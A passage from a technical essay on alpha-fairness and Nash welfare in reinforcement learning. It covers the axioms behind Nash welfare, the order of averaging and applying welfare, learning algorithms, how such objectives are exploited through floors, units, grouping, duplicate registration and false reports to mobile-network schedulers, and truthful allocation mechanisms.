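A small gain for a group with utility u raises welfare by $u^{-\alpha}$ per unit. If group B has twice the utility of group A, a unit for A therefore counts $2^\alpha$ times as much as a unit for B, or twice as much at α = 1, four times at α = 2 and 32 times at α = 5. Setting α to 5 means accepting a loss of up to 32 small units for B for each one that A gains.

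Alpha also determines what happens when one group becomes better at using the money. Suppose group 1's utility from a share b rises from 4b to 9b. At α = 0.5, group 1 gets 90% of the budget instead of 80%, and group 2's utility falls from 0.2 to 0.1. At α = 1, the budget stays evenly split and group 2's utility stays at 0.5. At α = 2, group 1's share falls from a third to a quarter, and both groups gain, ending with utilities of 2.25 and 0.75. The less productive group therefore loses from the other's progress when α is below 1 and gains when it is above 1. I suspect few designers consider this when they choose α.

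Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, warn that small changes in the parameter can sometimes produce very different policies. They use generalised means with an exponent p = 1 − α, which rank any fixed set of utilities in the same order as the α-based welfare function. They suggest giving the decision-maker a short menu of policies, with at least one that comes close to the best achievable welfare at every p. One test used an Indian maternal-health programme that can phone only some of its participants each week. At every p they checked, a single policy reached at least 92% of the welfare of the best policy in a fixed collection of trained policies, and a menu of two reached 98%.

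Those percentages can make the choice look less important than it is. In the budget example, the allocation for α = 2 achieves 94% of the best Nash welfare, measured as the geometric mean, but it gives group 1 a third less than the Nash allocation does and group 2 a third more.

### The axioms behind Nash welfare

In 1950 John Nash showed that, when two parties bargain, four conditions single out the agreement with the largest product of their gains over having no deal. No other agreement may be better for both parties, and the result must not depend on which party has which name, the units of utility, or whether agreements they would not have chosen are available. Kaneko and Nakamura extended the idea to a whole society in 1979.

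In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) adapt Kaneko and Nakamura's axioms to policies. First, a policy must score higher than another if it is better for at least one group and worse for none. Second, swapping the groups' names must not change the ranking. Third, if one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must tie with it. Fourth, the ranking of two policies may depend only on the ratio between each group's utilities under them. Mandal and Gan prove that if every state offers at least four actions, only Nash welfare and functions that rank policies identically to it satisfy all four axioms. Maximin fails the first and fourth. Generalised Gini welfare, which sorts the utilities and gives the lowest ones the largest weights, fails the fourth.

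The case for Nash welfare depends heavily on the axiom about ratios, which is easy to dispute. Moving from (2, 0.5) to (4, 0.25) doubles one utility and halves the other, so Nash welfare doesn't change. At α = 2, the same move clearly lowers welfare. Someone who thinks that halving a group's utility does more harm when the group has little to begin with should reject the axiom, and with it the claim that Nash welfare is the only acceptable choice. A designer who accepts the axiom gets a ranking that doesn't depend on the units used to measure each group's utility.

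Mandal and Gan also prove that with n groups, the best Nash policy gives each group at least 1/n of what it would get under the best maximin policy. In the budget example, this guarantees group 2 a utility of at least 0.4, and it gets 0.5. With ten groups the guarantee is only a tenth, and they show that it can't be improved.

### Averaging before or after

A policy's results vary from run to run. The designer can average each group's utility over the runs and then apply the welfare function, or apply it to every run and average the results:

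$$W(\mathbb{E}[u])\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbb{E}[W(u)].$$

Suppose a coin toss decides which of two groups gets everything, so that the utilities are either (4, 0) or (0, 4). The expected utilities are (2, 2), and their Nash welfare, again as a geometric mean, is 2. But Nash welfare is 0 in both possible runs, so expected Nash welfare is 0. A policy that guarantees both groups 1.9 scores 1.9 on either measure, so it ranks below the coin toss on the Nash welfare of expected utilities but well above it on expected Nash welfare.

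*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses expected welfare to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode (a run from start to finish). *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the welfare of expected utilities, arguing that expected welfare can't guarantee fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear. The nonlinearity explains why averaging before applying the welfare function gives a different result from averaging after, but it doesn't show which order is fairer.

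The economist Peter Diamond gave a better argument in 1967. If two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to the first person. Expected Nash welfare is 0 in both cases, but the Nash welfare of expected utilities is higher for the coin toss, because each person has an even chance. One reply is that after the coin lands, the same reasoning seems to require another toss, and then another. Mark Machina answered in 1989 that the loser has already had a fair chance, and that this still counts after the toss.

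*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) shows how behaviour changes depending on whether the welfare function is applied before or after averaging over episodes. A simulated taxi trained on expected welfare served both groups of passengers in every one of 100 episodes. When trained on the welfare of expected utilities, it served only one group per episode, sometimes the first and sometimes the second. In a maze task with three objectives, the welfare of expected utilities gave higher average returns, but the returns varied much more between episodes. *AETDICE* also offers a family of objectives in between, which apply part of the nonlinearity to each episode and part to the averages.

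The usual advice, which Kim, Moondra and colleagues repeat, is to use expected welfare when a single run matters, and the welfare of expected utilities when the policy runs many times and the rewards accumulate. I think the second choice also requires the same people to be present in each run. If the taxi serves the same town every day, a group ignored on Monday may be served on Tuesday. If each episode is set in a different town, or covers the entire working life of a lending system, what happens in one episode can't compensate people in another. Averaging utilities across episodes before computing welfare would then hide the unfairness, much as averaging wealth across random seeds hid part of the gap in Eutopia.

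Using expected welfare also requires choosing between formulas that rank certain outcomes identically but can rank random ones differently. Suppose two groups receive either (1, 1) for certain or the result of a coin toss between (0.25, 0.25) and (2.25, 2.25). The expected geometric mean is higher for the coin toss, at 1.25 compared with 1 for the certain outcome. The expected sum of logarithms is higher for the certain outcome, at 0 compared with about −0.58 for the coin toss. Because the groups receive equal amounts in every case, the rankings differ only because of risk.

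### Why the best decision depends on the past

Like the long-term benefit rate, expected welfare isn't a sum of per-step rewards. Another unit of benefit adds more to welfare when it goes to a group that has received little, so the agent has to account for what each group has already received.

In the two-group version of an example from Fan and colleagues, chance first gives one unit to group A or group B, and the agent then decides which group gets a second unit. An agent with memory of the first step can give the second unit to the other group and always achieve a Nash welfare of 1. An agent that uses only the current state picks the other group half the time, so its Nash welfare averages 0.5. With n users, an agent without memory can't average more than 1/n.

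The standard remedy is to include each group's running total in the state. Kim, Suh and colleagues then define the reward for a decision as how much it raises welfare. If group A has 1 unit and group B has 4, another unit for A is worth log 2 − log 1 = 0.69, and another unit for B is worth log 5 − log 4 = 0.22. If A had 8, its next unit would be worth only 0.12, so B should get it. These rewards add up exactly to the welfare at the end of the episode, so an ordinary algorithm can maximise them.

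The deployed system has to keep observing those totals, a practical difficulty that *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) describes. This is a serious problem in lending, where the benefit of a loan may take years to appear. A bank that substitutes the number of approvals is again counting every approval as 1.

Maximising the welfare of expected utilities doesn't require this memory, provided the policy can randomise. For any policy with memory, there is a randomised policy that uses only the current state and the time and achieves the same averages. But the value of a decision depends on the averages the whole policy produces, so the learner can't judge decisions one at a time.

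### Learning to maximise Nash welfare

Fan and colleagues prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, even if the states fit in a small table and nothing is random. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the best. Their proof starts from the problem of allocating indivisible goods, which is known to be hard. Each good becomes a state, and the agent's action is to give it to one of the users. An algorithm that could solve every such decision process could solve every allocation problem. Nash welfare of expected utilities is much easier to maximise, because giving a good to each of two users half the time has the same effect on the averages as splitting it between them.

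Their algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, modifies Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates of the future reward from each action in each state. Each entry in the new table is a list of estimates Q, one per user. At step c of an episode, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

$$W\big(u_{\text{so far}}+\gamma^{c}\,Q(s,a)\big),$$

where $u_{\text{so far}}$ is what the users have received and γ is the discount factor. The entries are averages over possible futures. A future coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4) therefore enters the calculation as (2, 2), which is exactly what Fan and colleagues wanted to avoid, although the agent can still react once the coin has landed.

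They also claim to prove that the table converges. The proof relies on an update always bringing two different tables closer together, which appears to be wrong. Suppose the options in the next state are (4.01, 1) and (1, 4) in one table, and (4, 1) and (1, 4.01) in the other. Corresponding entries differ by at most 0.01, but the best option is (4.01, 1) in the first table and (1, 4.01) in the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, an update based on these options can leave the tables about 2.7 apart. The algorithm may well converge in practice, but this argument doesn't prove it.

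In the experiments, a taxi in a grid world earned a separate reward for each route. Averaged over 50 runs, Welfare Q-Learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total reward. An agent that maximised a weighted sum of the rewards had the highest total but the lowest Nash welfare, because no set of weights made it serve every route. A simple rotation between routes came close to Welfare Q-Learning, but only after a search for the best time to switch.

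In a second task, agents collected gold, gems and swords. The weighted-sum agent neglected swords, and when Fan and colleagues raised the reward for swords, it neglected gems instead. The Nash agent collected about the same mix both times. Learning slowed as the number of users grew, and all the experiments used small simulated grids.

Mandal and Gan ask how much welfare a learner loses while it is still finding out how its environment works. They define regret as the total shortfall from the best policy over T episodes, and apply each welfare function to expected utilities. With n groups, H steps per episode, S states and A actions, their bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, are:

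| Welfare function | Regret is at most | Some problems force at least |
|---|---|---|
| Nash (product) | $nH^{n+1}S\sqrt{AT}$ | $n(H/2)^n\sqrt{SAT}$ |
| Maximin | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ |
| Generalised Gini | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ |

With five groups and ten steps, the upper bound for Nash welfare is 50,000 times the one for maximin. Much of this gap comes from scale, because the product of five utilities can reach 100,000 when each can be as high as 10, whereas the minimum can't exceed 10. As a share of the largest possible score, the Nash bound is only five times as large. However, a common reason for wanting a fairness term is that groups compete for the same steps. If the five groups compete for the same ten steps, each can get about 2, the best product is 32, and the Nash bound guarantees almost nothing.

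Other researchers have avoided Q-tables. *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (2021) adjusts the policy directly. For several agents learning together, *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) bases alpha-fairness on the payoffs each agent has accumulated so far. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports less inequality and high total reward in two games where agents are tempted to overuse or neglect a shared resource.

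### Learning from existing records

A bank can't try out thousands of bad policies on its customers, so it needs offline methods, which learn from records of past decisions. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) optimises how often each decision occurs in each state. A group's expected utility is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so maximising a welfare function of the groups' expected utilities becomes a convex problem. A parameter β controls the penalty on policies that stray far from the records, where the data give little evidence of what would happen.

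As it trains, FairDICE learns a weight for each group. Under Nash welfare the weight is one divided by the group's utility, so in the budget example, where the utilities are (2, 0.5), the weights are 0.5 and 2. If an ordinary algorithm used these as fixed weights, the weighted sum would be 0.5 × 4b + 2(1 − b) = 2 for every b, so giving the whole budget to either group would score as well as splitting it. Kim, Lee and colleagues show that the penalty for departing from the records removes such ties.

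In a grid with three goals, FairDICE earned about 5% less total reward than an agent that maximised the sum. Jain's index, which is 1 when all the goals receive equal reward, rose from 0.50 to 0.996. Kim, Lee and colleagues also reported strong results in simulated robot control across a wide range of β.

The robot results did not replicate. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, found a programming error that gave every recorded action the same weight in these tasks, so the learner was simply imitating the records and β made no difference. The original researchers confirmed the error. The corrected version did clearly better than imitation on one dataset, but on most it was about level even after tuning, and most values of β made it worse. Adema and colleagues found no reliable way to choose β in advance. They did replicate the grid results once they had the original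 code.

Biased records are a more basic problem for lending, because a bank that needs a fairness term probably has them. When 80% of the visits in the grid data went to one goal, FairDICE still improved on the agent that maximised the sum, but Jain's index peaked at 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for balanced data. Adema and colleagues also built a simulation of 100 people in five groups, in which groups that have received more get better options later. FairDICE came close to a fair policy when it learned from random decisions but failed when it learned from biased ones.

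Siddique and colleagues start from a trained policy instead of records. They leave the policy unchanged and multiply its action probabilities by scores that favour generalised Gini welfare. They report higher welfare with little loss of the original reward. The scores come from a separate network trained on the old policy's behaviour, with some exploration. Multiplication can't raise a probability of zero, so if a lender's old policy never approves a certain kind of applicant, the adjusted policy won't either.

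## How alpha-fairness and Nash welfare are exploited

In the budget example, a city gives a share b of its budget to group 1, whose utility is 4b, and the rest to group 2, whose utility is 1 − b. An even split maximizes Nash welfare and gives utilities of (2, 0.5). But the formula doesn't specify what counts as zero utility, which units to use, who belongs to each group or whose figures to believe, and a small change in any of these can move most of the budget.

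Some of these changes are design errors, while others can be exploited by a learner or by the recipients. Most follow from arithmetic, and few have been observed in trained agents. The best evidence about recipients comes from mobile networks and the internet, where engineers wrote the allocation rules by hand.

### Counting existing wealth

Suppose each group already has wealth worth 10 units, and the designer counts it as part of the group's utility. The city then maximises

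$$\log(10+4b)+\log(11-b).$$

Splitting the budget evenly gives the two groups utilities of 12 and 10.5, so Nash welfare, the product of the utilities, is 126. Giving the whole budget to group 1 gives utilities of 14 and 10, with a product of 140. The policy with the highest Nash welfare therefore gives group 2 none of the budget.

This happens because Nash welfare depends on percentage gains. From a starting wealth of 10, the whole budget would raise group 1's utility by 40% but group 2's by only 10%. From zero, any amount is an infinite percentage gain, which is why group 2 did well in the original example. If both groups start with wealth w, group 1's best share is (4 + 3w)/8, so group 2 gets nothing once w reaches 4/3. A larger alpha helps, but slowly. With a starting wealth of 10, group 2 still gets nothing until alpha exceeds about 4.1.

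This is a design error, since a learner that abandons group 2 here has correctly optimised its objective. But it makes sense to count wealth if the designer wants to help the poorer group first. If group 1 has 10 units and group 2 has none, counting wealth sends the whole budget to group 2, while counting only gains still splits it evenly.

A designer can instead follow Nash's bargaining theory and count only gains over a stated zero point, such as what each group would have had without the programme. Someone then has to estimate the zero point, and recipients have a reason to exaggerate it. Suppose the programme replaces an older one, and group 2 claims that the older one gave it 0.2 units. Its gain is then 0.8 − b, and the best split gives it 60% of the budget instead of 50%, whether or not the claim is true.

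Gains can also be negative, for instance if loans lower a group's credit scores. If the designer multiplies the gains together, (−2, −2) scores 4, the same as (2, 2), so a learner could raise its score by harming both groups more. Logarithms prevent this because they are undefined for negative numbers, but the designer must then decide how to treat policies that cause losses. Fan and colleagues consider only policies whose accumulated rewards are never negative. In lending, that rule might exclude every policy if a group's scores are falling for reasons the bank can't control.

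### Floors that make neglect free

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which crashes or destabilises training. Fan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant λ, so that each user contributes log(u + λ), as if everyone already had wealth of λ. In the budget example, a constant of 0.01 raises group 1's share from 50% to 50.4%, but a constant of 1 raises it to 87.5%. Whether a constant is small depends on the units, since 1 would be harmless if utilities ran into the thousands.

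Another option is to clip the utilities, replacing any value below a floor f with f. The even split still has a product of 1, but giving everything to group 1 now has a product of 4f, because group 2's utility of zero counts as f. Any floor above 0.25 therefore makes abandoning group 2 the best policy. This includes a floor of 0.3, even though group 2 would get 0.5 under the even split, because the learner can cut group 2 off, which makes the floor apply. The mistake is in the design, since that policy is the best one under the clipped term. At α = 2, abandoning group 2 becomes the best policy when the floor is above 0.5.

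With a lower floor, the learner itself can fail to find the best policy. Suppose the floor is 0.1 and training starts from a policy that gives group 1 95% of the budget. Group 2's true utility is 0.05, but it is measured as 0.1. Moving a little money to group 2 lowers group 1's utility and leaves group 2's measured utility at 0.1, so the score falls. A learner that improves in small steps will therefore shift money to group 1 until group 1 has everything. That policy scores 0.4, while an even split would score 1. A bank that starts training from its old profit-maximising policy could easily have this problem.

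The smoothing constant does not create this trap, because group 2's contribution always rises with its utility. But a small constant can let random errors in the estimate for the worst-served group dominate training. The weight on an extra unit of utility for a group is 1/(u + λ), so with λ = 0.001 a group at zero has a weight of 1,000, while a group at 0.5 has a weight of about 2. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, the agent trained with a smoothed Nash objective kept collecting all three kinds of resource, so neither problem was serious enough there to make it give up any of them.

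### Units

Suppose the city starts measuring group 2's utility in units a tenth of the size, so that every figure is ten times larger. Nothing changes for the people involved. If group 2's utility is now k(1 − b), the best split satisfies

$$\frac{b}{1-b}=\left(\frac{k}{4}\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

| α | Group 2's budget share, original units | Group 2's share, figures ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
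| 0 (sum) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 71% |
| 1 (Nash) | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 39% |
| Maximin limit | 80% | 29% |

Under Nash welfare, the new units add log 10 to every policy's score, so the ranking of policies stays the same. At every other value of alpha, whoever designs the database can move a large part of the budget through an arbitrary choice of units. Nash welfare was also unaffected by units for trained agents in Fan and colleagues' resource-gathering task. A smoothing constant makes it slightly sensitive to units, because the utilities grow tenfold and the constant doesn't.

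If recipients report their own utilities, they can do the rescaling themselves. Under maximin, group 2 gains by claiming half its true benefit. The city then sets 4b equal to 0.5(1 − b), which raises group 2's share of the budget from 80% to 89% and lowers group 1's utility from 0.8 to 0.44. When α is below 1, a group gains by exaggerating its benefit instead. At α = 0.5, group 2 can raise its share from 20% to 33% by claiming twice its true benefit.

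Under maximin, one group that is very hard to help can also take almost the whole budget. Suppose a third group would get only 0.05 units of utility from the entire budget. Maximin gives it 94% of the money, and all three groups end up with 0.047. Nash welfare gives each group a third of the money, for utilities of 1.33, 0.33 and 0.017. Someone who gives absolute priority to the worst-off could defend the maximin split, but should check how accurately the city measured the 0.05. The lender trained in Eutopia with a maximin term on wealth failed in a different way, strongly favouring women although men ended up poorer, so the learner caused at least part of that failure.

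### Who makes up a group

Splitting a budget evenly between groups can give individuals very different amounts. If group 1 has 900 members and group 2 has 100, half the budget each means nine times as much money per person in group 2. The designer can instead multiply each group's logarithm by its size, which gives group 1 90% of the budget and everyone the same amount of money. Choosing between these weightings is an ethical decision, and designers who use the usual formula, with equal weight per group, make it without anyone noticing.

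If the city records each group's average utility per member instead of its total, only the units change, and the Nash welfare allocation stays the same. At α = 2, the same switch cuts group 2's share from 67% to 40%.

Grouping can also hide inequality within a group. Suppose group 2 consists of two halves, and money spent on the second half produces only half as much utility. The figure of 1 − b is then correct only if the city serves just the first half. Maximizing Nash welfare over the two groups gives utilities of 2 for group 1, 0.5 for the first half of group 2 and zero for the second half. If the designer treats the halves as separate groups, each of the three groups gets a third of the budget, and the utilities are 1.33, 0.33 and 0.17. The learner's policy was already optimal under the original grouping, so the error lies in the grouping.

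Finer groups aren't automatically fairer, because the way the designer draws the boundaries affects how the budget is distributed. Dividing group 1 instead would have raised its total share from half to two-thirds.

An operator can also leave people out of the calculation, as with metrics that count only current applicants. If the city drops group 2 from the sum, the welfare of the best policy rises from log 1 = 0 to log 4 ≈ 1.39. Something similar happens in mobile networks, where the logarithmic objective is called proportional fairness. *Selective Fair Scheduling over Fading Channels* (2018) states that most operators are believed to tune their base stations to this objective. Users with very poor reception then take up a lot of airtime while receiving little data, and the existing remedy is to block anyone whose signal falls below a threshold. The paper reports that its own optimisation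 raised total throughput by 40% over this remedy when 5% of users had very poor reception, but total throughput does not measure how the blocked users fared.

### Registering twice

Recipients can increase their share by redrawing the groups themselves, for example by registering under several names. Suppose two people have equal claims on a budget. The sum of logarithms is highest when every name on the list gets an equal share, so each person gets half. If one of them registers under two names, each of the three names gets a third, and that person collects two-thirds. With k names, that person's share is k/(k + 1).

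In the budget example, group 2 can raise its share under Nash welfare from 50% to 67% by appearing under two names. Changing alpha doesn't prevent this, because any alpha above zero, like maximin, gives equal shares to otherwise identical names.

The internet has long had this problem. TCP, its main system for controlling congestion, is designed to give competing connections similar speeds, but a user can open as many connections as they like. If nine users of a link open one connection each and a tenth opens ten, the tenth gets 10/19, or 53%, of the capacity instead of 10%.

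Briscoe (2007), in *Flow Rate Fairness*, rejects sharing capacity equally between flows. He compares it to calling food rations fair because the boxes are the same size, however many boxes each person gets. A user can take more than their share by opening more flows than others or keeping them open longer, and he describes peer-to-peer file-sharing programs that did both. His argument applies equally to maximin and proportional fairness, because both would divide capacity among flows rather than users.

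Pairs of computers can get around a limit of one flow per pair by cooperating. Briscoe describes three pairs that relay parts of one another's traffic, so that their three flows look like nine. When n pairs cooperate like this, each gets about n times as much capacity as an ordinary pair competing with them. If the network instead tracks how much capacity each user has already received, a user can adopt a new identifier with no recorded use.

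Briscoe's paper is a polemic that explains the mechanism but does not measure how much capacity users gained. There is some evidence that the practice was spreading commercially. In *opening multiple TCP connections getting popular* (2007), a mailing-list discussion, one participant complained that the marketing for such a product had fooled the technology assessors at a large internet provider. In the same discussion, Joe Touch argued that any version of TCP that is fair between users would need a way to defeat multiple connections, and Briscoe agreed.

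The obvious defence is to tie each share to a verified person or organisation, but identity checks cost money and can exclude people who lack the right documents. Cheaper substitutes have other flaws. For example, Briscoe points out that hundreds of accounts can share one internet address, so a rule of one share per address would make them all split a single share.

Briscoe prefers to measure how much congestion each customer causes for others. The network counts how much of a customer's traffic it had to drop or mark because of congestion, adds this up over all their connections, and can limit the total with a quota. Splitting one transfer into ten doesn't change the total. But the quota depends on what the customer pays, which Briscoe defends as the kind of fairness people grudgingly accept in a market. A quota based on payment may suit bandwidth, but it would be hard to justify for vaccines.

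### False reports to a mobile network

A mobile phone can also claim a larger share by lying about its reception. Base stations commonly use a proportional-fair scheduler, which divides time into slots of about two milliseconds and gives each slot to the user k with the highest ratio

$$\frac{r_k(t)}{R_k(t-1)}.$$

Here $r_k$ is the speed the user could receive now, and $R_k$ is their average speed so far. Giving a user a slot raises the logarithm of their average roughly in proportion to $r_k/R_k$, so the scheduler takes a small step toward higher Nash welfare each time. The average provides the memory that a Nash-maximising policy needs. The user's own phone reports $r_k$.

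*Exploiting and Defending Opportunistic Scheduling in Cellular Data Networks* (Racic, Ma and colleagues, 2010) simulated phones that win slots by exaggerating their reception. Each time a phone wins, its recorded average rises and everyone else's falls, so it has to make a bigger claim to win the next slot, until it reaches the top of the reporting scale. In a cell with 50 users, one cheating phone won an average of 19 slots in a row, and five working together won up to 99, or about a fifth of a second. They then had to stay quiet for at least 2,000 slots while their averages fell, so the scheduler's use of averages mostly limits this cheating within one cell.

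When a phone moves to another cell, the new base station doesn't receive its old average and gives it a new starting one, which is often low. A cheating phone in an area covered by two base stations can switch between them whenever its average gets too high, which works like the clean identifier Briscoe describes.

| Simulated cell of 50 users | No attack | One cheating phone per cell | Five per cell |
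|---|---|---|---|
| Slots taken by cheating phones | – | 64–88% | 79–95% |
| Average delay between packets for other users | 0.01 s | 0.81 s | 1.8 s |

The ranges reflect different rules for setting the starting average, the worst of which lets the phone report it. With one cheating phone in the cell, other users' speeds fell from 40–55 kilobits per second to 10–15, while the cheating phone received almost 1,500. Internet calling became unusable for everyone else because delays exceeded 0.4 seconds, the level above which they disrupt voice calls.

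Racic and colleagues tested a handoff procedure in which the two base stations agree on a starting average. It reduced the cheats' share to about what they could get by staying in a single cell. The starting average has to be high enough to remove the advantage of moving, but not so high that it starves honest users who are travelling between cells. Guaranteeing everyone a slot within each fixed window of time is another defence. It limits how many slots in a row anyone can take, but it lowers total throughput because the base station can't wait until each user's reception is good.

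Park, Yi and Kim (2014) dispute the size of the original effect in *Revisiting security of proportional fair scheduler in wireless cellular networks*. They argue that earlier studies largely ignored a correction that base stations already make. If a phone claims better reception than it has, the base station sends data too fast and the phone can't decode it. Each failure lowers the base station's estimate of the phone's reception by 0.5 steps, and each success raises it by 0.0555, so the estimate settles where about one transmission in ten fails. When they included this correction in simulations, a phone gained little by exaggerating its reception.

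Lying about failed transmissions as well as reception is more effective. A phone that exaggerates its reception and occasionally pretends to have received failed data can raise its raw speed, but ordinary applications gain little because data are missing. A phone that reports the worst possible reception and keeps asking for retransmissions can still block other users, because retransmissions take priority and the base station can't lower its estimate any further. Park and colleagues found that a phone can gain less for itself than Racic and colleagues had found, but that it can still harm others. Both groups relied on simulations, and Park and colleagues included more of the equipment that real base stations have.

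The most effective false report also depends on the system. In networks whose base stations use many antennas to serve several users at once, *Impact of Channel State Misreporting on Multi-user Massive MIMO Scheduling Performance* (2018) finds that a few users who understate their signal strength can slow others down, while overstatement helps the others. A defence against exaggeration alone would therefore miss the harmful reports. More false reporters don't always do more damage, because false reports also change which users the base station groups together. Pelechrinis, Krishanmurthy and Gkantsidis (2016), in *Trustworthy Operations in Cellular Networks*, attribute the vulnerability to the scheduler automatically accepting every phone's feedback, and propose a version designed for phones that send false feedback.

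### Misreporting preferences

When there are several goods to divide, people can gain by lying about how much they value each one, even under Nash welfare. These lies are harder to detect than false claims about reception, which a base station can check by sending data. A city can't easily check how much someone values a swimming lesson compared with a library book.

Suppose agent 1 wants only good 1, and agent 2 values both goods equally, at 0.5 each. If agent 1 gets a share x of good 1 and agent 2 gets everything else, agent 2's utility is 0.5(1 − x) + 0.5, and Nash welfare is the product

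$$x\,(1-0.5x).$$

This increases up to x = 1, so agent 1 gets all of good 1, and agent 2 gets good 2, for a utility of 0.5.

Suppose agent 2 claims to value good 1 at 0.9 and good 2 at 0.1. The product becomes x(1 − 0.9x), which is highest at x = 1/1.8 ≈ 0.56. Agent 2 keeps good 2 and also gets 44% of good 1, so its true utility is 0.5 × 0.44 + 0.5 = 0.72. Agent 1's utility falls from 1 to 0.56. The lie works because agent 2 would get good 2 anyway, since nobody else wants it. Claiming that good 2 is nearly worthless makes agent 2's utility appear low, so maximizing the product gives it a share of good 1, which both agents want. As the claimed value of good 1 approaches 1, agent 2's true utility approaches 0.75.

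The recipients cause this problem by misreporting, and neither a better learner nor a different zero point would stop it. In the one-good budget example, misreporting fails under Nash welfare because a group can lie only about the units of its utility, and changing those units doesn't change the allocation.

### Making honesty pay by withholding goods

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, look for allocation rules under which nobody can gain by lying. They note that no such rule can always produce the Nash allocation without payments, even for two agents and two goods. Their partial allocation mechanism comes as close as it can by discarding some of the goods.

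The mechanism first computes the Nash allocation from everyone's reports. Then, for each agent i, it computes the Nash allocation that the others would get if i weren't there. With equal weights, agent i keeps only a fraction

$$f_i=\frac{\text{product of the others' utilities with } i \text{ present}}{\text{product of the others' utilities without } i}$$

of each good in its Nash share. The more an agent's presence costs the others, the less it keeps.

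Agent i's final utility is its true utility from its Nash share multiplied by $f_i$. The numerator of this expression is the product of everyone's utilities, using i's true preferences, and the denominator doesn't depend on i's report. Agent i therefore does best when the product is as large as possible. The mechanism already maximizes that product when i reports truthfully, so i can't gain by misreporting.

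In the example with two goods, the numbers come out like this:

| Rule | Agent 2's report | Agent 1's true utility | Agent 2's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare | Honest | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Nash welfare | Claims 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Partial allocation | Honest | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Partial allocation | Claims 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Agent 2 now loses a fifth of its utility by lying. But honest agent 1 has also lost half of good 1, and that half goes to nobody.

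Cole and colleagues prove that their truthful rule gives every agent at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the utility it would get under the Nash allocation. For two agents with equal weights, the guarantee is 50%. They also prove that no truthful rule can guarantee more than (n + 1)/(2n) with n agents, which is 75% for two agents and approaches 50% as n grows. The proof uses agents who each care mostly about a different good but could pretend to care about all goods equally. If a truthful rule treats genuinely indifferent agents well, it must give each of these agents at least as much as they would get by pretending, and there aren't enough goods to do that for all of them.

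The mechanism is truthful, and when agents' utilities are simple sums over goods, no agent would prefer someone else's final bundle to their own. It also works for many kinds of preferences, including those of computing jobs that need memory and processing power in fixed proportions.

In the budget example, however, reducing the groups' shares prevents no manipulation, because neither group could have gained by lying even without the reduction. Each group's Nash share is half the budget, and each would get all of it if the other weren't there, so each keeps only half of its share. Utilities fall from (2, 0.5) to (1, 0.25). If the city weights the groups by their sizes of 900 and 100, the losses are also unequal. Group 1 keeps 77% of its Nash share and group 2 keeps only 39%.

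The city must also be willing to waste the money it withholds. If it later returns that money to the same groups according to their reports, they may again gain by lying. Cole and colleagues compare the withheld goods to a payment and suggest that an organisation could use them for something else. A computing company could perhaps leave some machines idle or give them to another team, but a health service is very unlikely to withhold half its vaccines to discourage false reports.

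A second mechanism wastes less when many people compete for few goods. Cole and colleagues had in mind the privatisation of Czechoslovakia's state firms in the early 1990s, when citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 companies. In the mechanism, everyone has one unit of play money, and each good has a price p at which demand matches supply. Each person is guaranteed at least a fraction p/⌈p⌉ of their Nash utility, where ⌈p⌉ is p rounded up and p is the price of the good that makes this fraction lowest. If that price is 1.2, the guarantee is only 60%, but at 10.5 it is 95%. For two agents, *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* (2019) describes a truthful rule that runs partial allocation alongside another mechanism and picks the result with the higher total utility. The result has at least two-thirds of the best possible total, though one agent can still get little.

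These theorems cover a single division of goods based on reports. A learned policy that updates its estimates after each round gives recipients another reason to lie, because a false report today can change what the policy offers next year. Partial allocation also doesn't stop people from registering twice. Two honest claimants to one good would each receive 25% of it. If one of them registers under two names, each of the three names keeps 4/9 of its one-third share, so the cheat gets about 30% of the good and the honest claimant gets about 15%. The city would still have to check identities as well as withhold part of the budget.

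## Testing a trained policy for gamed fairness

A policy that games its fairness term still scores well on that term, so a designer needs other tests to detect the gaming. The seven steps below are ordered roughly from least to most work. The first five mainly require the trained policy, its training logs and a simulator, and sometimes a second training run for comparison. The last two may require many runs under different assumptions. Evidence about real people has to come from records of past decisions and from monitoring the system in use.

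### 1. Write down the harm before training

The designer writes down the harm that the fairness term is meant to prevent and picks a measure of that harm that is not part of the objective. For a lender with a parity constraint, the harm might be that group A ends up with worse credit than it would without the constraint. The measure would be the change in the mean credit score of the whole group, including people the lender refused. The designer catches a poor criterion this way, sometimes before training starts.

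The measure becomes less useful each time the designer uses it to choose between policies. Suppose a bank trains 1,000 policies that all have a true gap of 5 points, and measures each gap with an independent random error of about 1 point. The policy with the smallest measured gap will show about 1.8 points by luck alone, so the bank should measure that policy again on fresh data.

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in US lending. A few described building thousands of candidate models and picking the fairest of those that performed almost as well as the best. One lender gives its modellers an automatic bias check but limits how often they can run it for legal reasons, since enough runs would indirectly reveal applicants' race. The limit also makes it harder to tune a model to the check.

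### 2. Compare with policies nobody would want

The table uses the earlier worked example in which group A is 20% of the population and the demographic-parity lender lowers that group's scores. It adds three policies that take no skill to design.

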